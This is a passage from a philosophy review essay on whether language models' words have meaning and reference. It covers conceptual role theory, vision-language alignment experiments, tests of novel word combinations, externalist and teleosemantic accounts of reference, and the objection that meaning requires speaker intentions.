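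Their first case is the word "and", which ought to be an easy one for conceptual role theory because it doesn't refer to anything. Logic courses teach two rules for it. From two statements one may infer their conjunction, and from a conjunction one may infer either statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that these rules give the meaning of "and" and that language models follow them. But electrical circuits have the same structure. An AND-gate has two inputs and one output:

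| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high voltage | high voltage | high voltage |
| high voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| low voltage | high voltage | low voltage |
| low voltage | low voltage | low voltage |

Suppose a circuit outputs high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. It may also be part of an electrical panel, where the voltages stand for nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the strings on either side of it say something that could be true or false. They argue on other grounds that a model's strings don't say anything of that kind.

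That last step will not persuade Piantadosi and Hill, who think that a model's sentences do have content and get it from their roles. But the circuit is a problem for them even without that step. They say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for "true" and "false". In pure logic this is not enough to make a symbol mean "and", because swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout would preserve all the relations among the four. Ordinary language may or may not have a similar symmetry.

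The second case is a language Hattiangadi and Schoubye call English*, which has the same syntax as English but "a wildly different semantic interpretation". If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on that text would plausibly learn exactly the same weights and give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the case against philosophers who compare models to photocopiers, but it applies equally to the view that a word's meaning is its role, since each word would have the same role in the model whichever language the text was in.

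English* could exist only if the whole vocabulary changed meaning together. If "knife" meant cloud and no other word changed, its speakers would have to write about keeping clouds in kitchen drawers. One way to change every word is to let "knife" apply to any spot exactly a mile north of a knife, "sharp" to any spot a mile north of something sharp, and so on. "The knife is sharp" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, though it is about a spot a mile north of the knife. The relations between the words do not rule out such a language, though no community would ever speak it.

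The relations among a person's brain states don't rule out the mile-north reading either. So the reinterpretation problem applies to any theory on which meaning consists entirely of relations inside a system, whether the system is a person or a machine. Those who hold such theories have to say what excludes the mile-north reading.

### Fitting the pattern of words onto the world

Søgaard answers that the pattern of relations among words is rich enough to settle what each word is about. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a 2022 paper of his, the vectors in a language model are "near isomorphic" to those for other languages and to perceptual and physical spaces. Two structures are isomorphic if their members can be paired off so that all the relations match. If words and things match closely enough, there may be only one good way to pair them, and we could then tell from the pattern alone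 what each word is about.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the vectors for three nonsense words have cosines of 0.8 for "dax" and "wug", 0.3 for "dax" and "blick", and 0.2 for "wug" and "blick". Suppose also that an image model gives cosines of 0.8 for cats and dogs, 0.3 for cats and aeroplanes, and 0.2 for dogs and aeroplanes. Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the pictures matches all three cosines, and it pairs "dax" with cats, "wug" with dogs and "blick" with aeroplanes.

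Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey evidence that real models allow something similar. Guillaume Lample and colleagues lined up the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. For common pairs such as English and Spanish, their word-for-word translations matched or surpassed those of methods that used a dictionary. So someone could probably decode the nonsense version of English using ordinary Spanish text. This would still connect words only to other words, but other experiments connect words to pictures.

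Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried this with 33 vision models and 27 language models in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. For each category, such as cats, they averaged an image model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for descriptions. They then searched for the pairing of words with pictures that best matched the similarities among the language vectors to those among the picture vectors. The search is hard because ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings and twenty allow more than two billion billion. Ramidi and Scharp report that the method was up to 100% accurate in a test with ten categories, where the researchers could check every pairing. A classifier built on the same idea, which never saw a picture with its label, sorted a standard set of photographs into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared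 with 10% for guessing.

This bears directly on Bender and Koller's unfair test with unmatched photographs. For some sets of categories, text and pictures evidently hold enough information to work out which word goes with which kind of thing. But Schnaus and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of categories, and they developed a way to select sets that were likely to be matched accurately. Someone had also sorted the pictures into categories beforehand, whereas a child or an octopus would have to do the sorting as well as the matching.

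A few known words make the matching easier. In work by Aho and colleagues, also described by Ramidi and Scharp, a program that had already learned some words had to match two new words to two new pictures. It was right about 80% of the time when it had learned about 21 words and about 90% when it had learned 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it had learned its first words in roughly the order children do. This is a milder form of the reply, in which a few words connect to the world directly and others connect to it through the pattern. It resembles Harnad's proposal, but uses similarity where he used definitions.

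Two recent studies suggest that the match is only partial. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that text and image models agree about broad classes nearly as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less well about which items within a class are most alike. It calls text and image models "differently organized maps". Longer captions improved the agreement only up to a point, and agreement with vision models has stopped rising in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it still rises with newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But they also found that text and image models agree much less than pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. On this evidence, the pattern could separate words for animals from words for vehicles more reliably than it could separate words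 for similar things.

Even a perfect match would not quite prove Søgaard's point. Ramidi and Scharp point out that dragons are grouped near serpents and monsters in English words, Portuguese words and pictures, although dragons don't exist. They add that models may share a structure because of the algorithms that produce vectors, or because all the data come from human beings on Earth. The mile-north reading is also a difficulty, because its inventor designed it to preserve every relation. The match with pictures excludes it only if we require that words with similar vectors stand for things that really look or behave alike. That requirement is reasonable, but it comes from outside the pattern of words. So even on this reply, relations among words need something to match before they settle what the words are about. In these experiments, a researcher supplied the pictures and performed the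 match, rather than a model that had only read text.

### Roles that reach the world

A simpler reply is to extend a word's role to include its links to perception and action. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe conceptual role theory as covering a concept's part in guiding action as well as in reasoning. On this version, the role of "knife" includes how seeing a knife leads people to think of knives, and how a request for one leads them to open a drawer. They don't reach for a spot a mile north of the drawer, so the extended role rules out English* as a rival interpretation.

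This reply solves the reinterpretation problem better than Søgaard's but concedes more, because it counts perception and action as parts of meaning, which is most of what Lake and Murphy asked for. A model that has only read text then has an incomplete role for "knife", and the dispute is over whether to call that a meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would, though they accept that the most human-like understanding may require experience of acting and of surroundings like ours. Lake and Murphy could agree with all of that and still say that text alone is no basis for a theory of human word meaning.

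How much of a word's role a text-only model misses also varies from word to word. Nobody sees or handles a conjunction, so the model misses little of the role of "and". It misses more of the role of "justice", which people apply to events they witness, and a great deal of the role of "knife". This fits the finding that models differ most from people on ratings to do with the senses and movement. A multimodal model captures more of the role of "knife" than a text-only one, and conceptual role theory gives no reason to discount what the model learned from pictures.

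### Empty stores and cactus pigs

If a word's meaning is its role among other words, then a model has the meaning only if it gives the word the right role. One test is to combine two familiar words in a new way and see how the model interprets the combination. Interpreting new combinations is also one of Lake and Murphy's five requirements.

Some combinations of words are harder to explain than others. A theory can handle "purple jacket" by taking what people know about jackets and setting the colour to purple. But in other combinations, the relation between the words varies. An ocean view is a view of the ocean, an ocean wave is part of it, and an ocean book is about it. Some combinations also describe things with properties that neither word suggests by itself. Empty stores lose money, though stores and empty things generally don't. To see why, people have to know that stores make money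 by selling to customers and that an empty store has no customers.

Murphy tested this in 1988 with 18 such phrases. Some people rated how typical a property was of the whole phrase, and others rated it for the adjective or the noun alone. In 15 cases the property was most typical of the whole phrase. Lake and Murphy gave these 15 to GPT-2. For "lose money", they compared how probable GPT-2 found those words after "Empty stores", "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular stores" and "Empty things". An answer counted as correct if "Empty stores" came first. Some of the results were:

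| Phrase and property | GPT-2's most typical case |
|---|---|
| Sliced apples are cooked in a pie | Sliced apples |
| Short pants expose knees | Short pants |
| Empty stores lose money | Regular stores |
| Ancient saws are rusty | New saws |
| Dirty bowls are sticky | Dirty things |

GPT-2 matched people on 7 of the 15, where guessing among five options would give 3. It again matched on 7 when the researchers added a sentence of context first. Two of its successes may have come from repeated words, as in "Russian novels are written in Russian". The test can also understate GPT-2's ability, because it measures what people are likely to write next, and nobody needs to write that dirty bowls are sticky. But that doesn't easily explain why GPT-2 favored describing new saws as rusty.

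These results are about a model from 2019, and phrases like "sliced apples" are common enough for it to have read them many times. Lake and Murphy note that people can also understand entirely new phrases, such as "cactus pig" or "snow soda". Later models have done well at interpreting new phrases. In an experiment described in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025), a model paraphrased standard noun compounds nearly perfectly and did better than people on new ones. In an informal test in *Dancing with Deer* (2025), researchers invented ten expressions, such as "to wink at Pringles", and defined them in the prompt. The models correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) reports that models can extend what they know to new adjective-noun pairs, but their answers do not reproduce the full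 range of human answers.

Models have more trouble when they have to produce the combination. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, collected 12,315 examples of phrases paired with properties, many from comparisons such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Most of the phrases are unusual. Their two main words typically occur together about half as often as chance would predict, compared with about 55 times as often for the words in a standard list of two-word concepts. In one task, six models had to name a property that arises only from the combination, such as "unstable" for the apple on a toothpick. In another, they had to invent a phrase from a noun and a property, such as "apple" and "rare". "A blue apple" is a good answer, because neither apples nor blue things are rare.

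The researchers had a language model score how strongly each property went with the phrase and with its parts, and its scores closely matched human judgments. The properties GPT-4o named scored 83 for the whole phrase and 44 for the parts. When it invented phrases, the scores were 70 and 53. It often chose a part that already had the property, so the combination added little. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, also struggled. The task takes some creativity as well as knowledge of the words, and a person who understands "blue apple" might not come up with it either. Still, Lake and Murphy's requirement covers producing combinations as well as understanding them.

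Small models give inconsistent results even on simpler inferences. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The models had to recognize, for example, that an alleged thief may not be a thief, that a small elephant is not a small animal, and that a turncoat is not a kind of coat. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could tell valid inferences from invalid ones more often than chance, which suggests that those states contained information the models' answers didn't reflect. Some failures may not be about meaning. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the elephant questions, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers were yes.

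Other experiments test whether a model can work out the role of a new word. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could tell from context whether an invented word stood for a container or for its contents, and that their preferences resembled people's. They did less well with adjectives like "asleep". English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child", and they extend this pattern to invented adjectives of the same type. The models followed the pattern only with familiar adjectives, perhaps because they did not recognize the invented ones as the same type.

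The hardest test of this kind is in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026). They wrote descriptions of fictional languages whose rules go against the usual patterns of text, and gave models the descriptions but no examples. A system that relied only on which words tend to occur together should have been drawn to the wrong answers. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the description, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied a lot between models. Zimmerman and colleagues say this proves that models can work from the meaning of an instruction, but they don't present it as evidence that models understand as people do. The result also supports Piantadosi and Hill, because it shows that a description can give words new roles in a model, much as the arrival of credit cards changed what people knew about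 paying for stamps.

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, at least at interpretation. The old objection that models cannot combine words in new ways is no longer true in general. But no score on such a test could solve the reinterpretation problem, because speakers of English* also write that empty stores lose money. If a model's word "store" is about stores, that must be because of something besides its relations to other words.

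## The reply that words keep their reference when a model learns them

English and the invented language English* would have the same pattern of words but different histories. English speakers learned "store" from people who used it to talk about stores, who had learned it from earlier speakers, and so on back to whoever first used the word for such a place. Externalists in the philosophy of language hold that facts of this kind, outside the speaker's head, settle what a word refers to. If they are right, the words of two language models with identical weights could refer to different things, because one model learned from English text and the other from English*. Neither model would have to infer what its words refer to from the pattern of words.

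### Luke, Peano and Gödel

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) summarizes the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names refer. Someone first names a thing, either in its presence, as at a baptism, or by a description, as when someone names the first buyer of a certain book "Alfred". Other people pick up the name and pass it on. If each of them preserves its reference, the last speaker in the chain refers to the same thing as the first, whatever the last speaker believes about it. Kripke and another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, argued in the 1970s against the older view that a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer.

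Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this theory to language models. Their example is Luke, a student in a logic class who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. It was actually Kurt Gödel who proved this, but Luke believes the article and texts the news to a friend. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false, because Peano didn't prove this. So Luke has referred to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is mistaken and he could not tell Peano from Gödel.

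Luke presumably also believes that people called this man "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a reply from Kripke to argue that Luke's reference to Peano doesn't depend on this belief. Suppose that both mathematicians went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes, and that later writers gave them the names we know. Luke would then also be wrong about what Peano's contemporaries called him, but he would still refer to Peano.

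Putnam made a similar point about general words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. This is partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

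The grounding objection holds that a text-trained model's words cannot refer because the model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model receives "forms with particular histories of referential use", and that these histories count whether or not the model has access to them. Luke had no access to the history of "Peano" either. If a model learned from the same article and produced the same false sentence, its lack of experience with Peano would be no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's.

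They stop short of concluding that models' words refer. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and they have no decisive argument either way. One reason to think a model does belong is that chatbots use language in ordinary ways. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree, but models are best at learning connections between words.

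They end with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and has contact with other people only through a text screen. Izzy gradually learns to use it, and can write "Get me out of here!" or repeat Luke's mistake about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano, so isolation from the world does not seem to prevent reference. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so the example can't show whether something with no wants could refer.

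Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. The objection depends on how contrastive explanations work. The presence of H₂O in the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ, but it may not explain why the word refers to anything at all. Similarly, the setting of a railway's points explains why a train went to Leeds and not York, but not why the train moved. If this is right, history can determine what a word refers to only if something else makes it refer at all, and speakers' intentions are an obvious candidate.

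### Does a borrower have to intend to borrow?

Kripke himself thought that a chain of use depends on intentions. Someone who hears a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. They got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but they use it to refer to the aardvark.

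Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this example against Mandelkern and Linzen. They call the view they attack "weak deference". It holds that a word has its conventional meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that has used it with that meaning. The aardvark's owner meets this condition but still doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that borrowing a reference requires an intention to borrow it, which they think a model cannot have.

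Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the point. They argue that reference requires at most an implicit intention to go along with the community's use of a word, which they call "lightweight". Luke has this intention and ants don't. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Nor can it be an explicit thought about how one's community uses the word, because children refer to things without ever having such a thought. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the lightweight intention, since someone might hold that intending anything takes consciousness or goals of one's own, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

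Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but they require the speaker to have a concept that explains his use of the name. On their account, Luke formed such a concept of Peano when he read the article. If he later called an aardvark "Peano", a second concept would have to explain those uses. They argue that a model has nothing comparable. It operates on numbers that stand for pieces of text, and would operate in the same way on numbers that stood for amino acids.

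The aardvark example supports less than they need. It shows that deciding to use a name for something new breaks the chain, but perhaps the chain continues whenever nobody makes such a decision. A parrot is a better test. Suppose one picks up "Napoleon" from an owner who lectures about the emperor. The parrot's use of the name has the right history, and the parrot hasn't decided to use it for something new, yet few people would say that the parrot refers to Napoleon. So reference probably requires more than history, and the difficult question is whether a model that can discuss Waterloo, and correct someone else's mistakes about it, has enough of whatever the parrot lacks.

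Models can also do something like naming the aardvark. If a user mentions a pet aardvark called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a current chatbot will talk about ants and termites. Its contextual vectors for the name presumably differ from those in a conversation about the emperor, as BERT's did for the two senses of "bank". This resembles having two concepts, but a difference between vectors is not by itself an intention.

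Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output could have meaning even if the model doesn't belong to a community. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe their view, a model is a little like a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means something, although the machine intends nothing, because Carson meant something and the machine preserved her text. A model's output could derive meaning in a similar way if the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model trained on English* would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so models must be sensitive only to the statistics of text.

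But a photocopier fails this test too. It would put the same marks on the page if *Silent Spring* were in English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Their other condition, that a copying process must preserve the meaning of its input, is more of a problem for the comparison, because a model puts Carson's words into new sentences instead of reproducing her text. It could inherit at most what the words referred to, so something else would have to explain how a new sentence comes to mean anything.

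### Names that many people share

Cappelen and Dever drop the requirement of intentions. They think philosophers have based theories of reference too closely on human speakers. On their account, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye present it, a speaker or a system keeps something like a file of information under each name, and the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information. The information doesn't have to be true. Suppose a model's file on Peano has ten entries. Eight trace back to Peano's life and work, and two, including the one about incompleteness, trace back to Gödel. The dominant source is Peano, so the name refers to Peano and the two entries from Gödel are errors about him.

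The view that a name refers to the dominant source of the information attached to it works well for a name with one famous bearer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's counterexample is "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people, for which they say a model has only one vector. If no single person is the dominant source of the information attached to the name, it refers to nobody. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the model refers to him even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

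Only the input vector is the same for every Muhammad, though. The contextual vectors in later layers can differ, and Cappelen and Dever could attach separate files to them. The customer with the credit score may not appear in the training data at all, but the principle that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote from Cappelen and Dever concerns information that a system received in training. For the model to refer to him, the principle would have to cover information that arrives during use, such as his bank records.

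Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that a model has any such files. They argue that a model can't store information about Peano, because the numbers it works with don't record that some strings of text refer to things in the world. Most effects do not represent their causes, so to answer this argument an externalist must explain when something inside a model represents something outside it.

### What reference leaves out

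Even if a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, the model may not have the word's meaning. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who locate meaning in the mind and distinguish it from reference. Frege's "the morning star" and "the evening star" illustrate the difference. The histories of both phrases lead back to Venus, so a purely historical account leaves out their different senses.

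A historical account also suits some words better than others. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes Koch's argument that text from language models can inherit reference from the training data, at least for proper names and what Koch calls paradigm terms. A chain can lead back to a person or a liquid, but it is much less clear where one for "and" or "perpetual motion machine" would end.

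Lake and Murphy could accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say, because they had already denied that knowing a word means knowing its reference. Externalism requires very little of a speaker who refers to something, so it explains little about what the speaker has in mind. Someone who could refer to knives only as Luke refers to Peano would not know enough about them to lay a table. The externalist reply works against the argument that words learned as bare forms cannot refer. It does not quite answer Bender and Koller's claim that a model cannot learn how forms relate to meanings, and Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge the difference between the two claims.

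### Five kinds of grounding

The arguments so far are mainly about the words a model produces. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask about the vectors behind them, and whether these can be about things outside language independently of how people interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023 and published the final version (2026) after much revision. They begin by separating five relations that researchers call grounding:

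| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding, so that both use the same concept |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding offers a way out of Harnad's dictionary. A mental image of a dog is another representation, so something has to explain why it is an image of a dog. The same is true of other words and of stored facts, and two speakers who settle on a shared meaning must already have representations that mean something. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*,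 agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

According to Rhee, the final version also uses the term "sensorimotor grounding" to mean direct contact between sensors and the world. That contact reaches beyond the system's own representations, so the argument against mental images does not rule it out. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a separate argument that reference doesn't require direct contact, and their theory of representation is meant to provide one.

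### Information and function

The theory comes from teleosemantics, which explains what a representation is about by its function. In the final version, a system's internal state is about something only if it stands in the right causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

Smoke meets the first condition because fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. But a representation can misrepresent things, which smoke can't do. The second condition makes such errors possible. The function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood is why animals still have them. In the same way, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there,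 they fail at their function and so misrepresent the scene. Learning can also give a state its function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-trained models meet the first condition indirectly. Dogs affect what people write about dogs, and what people write shapes the vectors. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. In a Brains Blog post on the final paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend entirely on other people's reports. Harnad would give this difference more weight, because someone who reads about uranium has already learned other words through their own senses and actions.

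The second condition is harder to meet. In the main stage of training, a model succeeds by predicting the next piece of text, which seems to give its vectors no function beyond text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the weights are adjusted to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Suppose the question is who proved arithmetic incomplete, and people prefer "Gödel" to "Peano" because it is accurate. Training then strengthens the internal states that led to "Gödel". Over many such comparisons, states persist because they carry information about how things are, and carrying it becomes their function. If the model still sometimes says "Peano", its states are failing at that function, much as the visual cells do in an illusion.

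Grindrod has objected that models owe most of their ability to the earlier stage of training, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal later stage determined whether their vectors are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's ability is a separate question from whether it has states that represent things. Many simple organisms have such states, and a very impressive system could have none.

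*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) makes a more damaging objection, that before fine-tuning a model's vectors represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs them toward human beliefs rather than the world. If the judges had read the same article as Luke and preferred "Peano", training would have strengthened the states that led to "Peano" in the same way. Those states would be malfunctioning if their function were to carry information about who proved the theorem, but not if it were to carry information about what the judges believe. The second function better fits the way training selects the states.

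A defender could say that the developers collected the judgments to make the model accurate. But then the function comes at least partly from the developers' purposes, as a can opener's does, and the model's meanings would depend on people more than Coelho Mollo and Millière intend. The objection is weaker where training doesn't rely on people's judgments. For example, developers also reward models for writing code that passes tests, and whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

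Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its vectors that record whether a square is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. When they changed the vectors to switch a piece from one player to the other, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

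The model evidently uses this information. But the rules of Othello determine the board from the moves, so a critic can say that the board is just a complicated pattern in the records of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect this kind of selection only in limited domains, since ordinary text has few rigid rules behind it.

Their theory gives history so much weight that two identical models can differ in whether they represent anything. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. It would give the same answers, but none of its internal states would be about anything until further training gave them a function. This is less strange if the purpose of talking about representation is to explain success. The explanation of the trained model's correct answers about Peano leads back to Peano, while the untrained model's are correct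 by luck. Still, on this theory, neither testing a model's behaviour nor inspecting its vectors could establish by itself that the vectors refer to anything.

### Images and bodies

By the same reasoning, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model may be able to meet both conditions through text and post-training, and adding a camera or a robot arm need not give any internal state a new function. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke instructions down into steps that the robot could perform, but nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its words kept whatever reference they already had. The Brains Blog post contrasts such systems with newer ones like Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images, language and movement with success at a task.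 Some of the newer systems' internal states may have acquired functions that depend on what happens to real objects.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are less convincing about CLIP, the model that learned to match pictures with captions. They doubt that CLIP's vectors refer to anything, because its training counted only correct matches as success. But a caption about a dog usually matches a picture because there was a dog in front of the camera. If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, matching captions should be able to select for states that track dogs. Unlike a judge's rating, the camera's record of the dog also doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it. So pictures may be a better source of reference than they allow, even if a model can achieve reference without pictures.

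A vector could also meet both conditions and still be about something other than what its word refers to. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models' representations have partly or fully "alien" contents, because training selects for different things than human life does. The vector for "knife" might track some feature of the world that helps a model predict text or earn good ratings but matches no human concept. The printed word "knife" would still refer to knives because of its history, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, even though the vector that produced it was about something else.

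### Bypassing the problem, or changing the picture

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argued in 2025 that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. This would explain how models can be useful even if their words have no reference of their own, since the people who wrote the training text had grounded words and so do the people who read the answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a related conclusion, that a system can have understanding without its states being directed at the world. Floridi and his co-authors can agree with the externalists that people originally connected words to what they refer to. They differ over whether that connection survives training, and a model's answers could be the same whether or not it does.

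Rhee accepts that reference can pass from people to models through text, but rejects the idea that a hook joins a single word to a single thing. Nobody can look into another person's mind and find such a hook. We judge that someone is referring to Paris by what they can do in conversation, such as accepting corrections, explaining how the city is related to other things and returning to the subject later. Rhee attributes this ability to a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social habits. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. Models have only the traces that these leave in language, and Rhee thinks models may have a derivative form of reference, stored in their weights and brought out by context.

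A profile made only of patterns in language would face the reinterpretation problem, but Rhee avoids it by keeping the historical chain. The profile explains how one of a word's many associations becomes active in a particular context. Together, the chain and the profile suit names that many people share. The history of "Muhammad" leads back to millions of people, but the profile that a conversation about a credit score activates could single out the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that context can make one reading more natural, but only a speaker's intention can make it the right one.

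## The intention objection: meaning needs a speaker who means something

The idea that a speaker's intention decides between two readings of a word fits the usual picture of talking, in which people first have something to say and then find words for it. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt developed this picture into a detailed model of speech. In Lake and Murphy's summary of such models, a sentence begins as a thought the speaker wants to communicate. The speaker matches words to the parts of the thought, picks a suitable grammatical structure, and then works out the sounds and the movements that produce them.

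Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain how word choice works in models of this kind. The concept of a dog activates the word "dog" and, more weakly, related words such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". Only the most active word goes on to the later stages. This is usually the right word, but sometimes it is a related one, as when a speaker thinking of a tennis racket says "tennis bat". The process is automatic and unconscious, so the speaker can't supervise it.

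Levelt's model explains how a thought becomes a sentence, while the philosopher Paul Grice asked what it is for someone to mean something by a sentence. Suppose a dinner guest wants a clean knife. She could leave the dirty one where her host will notice it, and he might replace it without realizing that she wanted him to. If she says "This knife is dirty", she intends him to recognize what she is trying to get across and relies on his doing so. On Grice's 1957 account, she means something only if she has this second kind of intention. Other philosophers have since extended the role of intentions from what speakers mean to what their words mean. David Kaplan, for example, held that intention determines even which word a person has uttered, such as whether "racket" is the word for a noise or for sports equipment.

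### Fluency without goals

Lake and Murphy observe that people tend to mention things that are missing or wrong, or that they would like to happen, rather than name whatever they see. A theory of word meaning therefore has to explain how a speaker gets from an idea to a word. Lake and Murphy object that text-trained models have no ideas to start from, because they represent only how words relate to other words.

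In 2020 Lake and Murphy found that dialogue systems tended to have either goals or fluency. Booking programs had a goal, such as selling a ticket or reserving a table, but little language beyond their canned phrases. "Chit-chat" systems, which learned from large collections of conversations, were fluent but only reacted to what the user had typed. Engineers had tried adding a vector for a persona to make a chat system's personality and goals more consistent, but Lake and Murphy thought this supplied goals only very implicitly. They expected a system trained only on text to have difficulty learning internal representations that could direct its choice of words.

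Current assistants combine the two abilities. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It found almost a dozen real camps, and his children are now enrolled in one. By the standard that Lake and Murphy applied to booking programs, such an assistant has goals. But they also wrote that only people choose words on the basis of "genuine ideas, desires, and plans", so the objection now depends on what makes a goal genuine. By this second standard, the booking program had no goals either, because selling tickets was really its owner's aim.

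Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests that instead of asking whether a model understands, we can ask the more definite question of whether it has the kind of reasons for what it writes that people have in conversation. For example, people ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer.

### Bats, glasses and a tall child

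Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no such intentions behind them and therefore mean nothing. Their first premise is that the literal meaning of what someone says depends on the speaker's intentions. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners reasonably understood her differently.

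Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same pattern with pronouns and adjectives. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. Readers who know that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far will assume that Sita was. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. They hold that in each case the speaker's intention determines the right reading.

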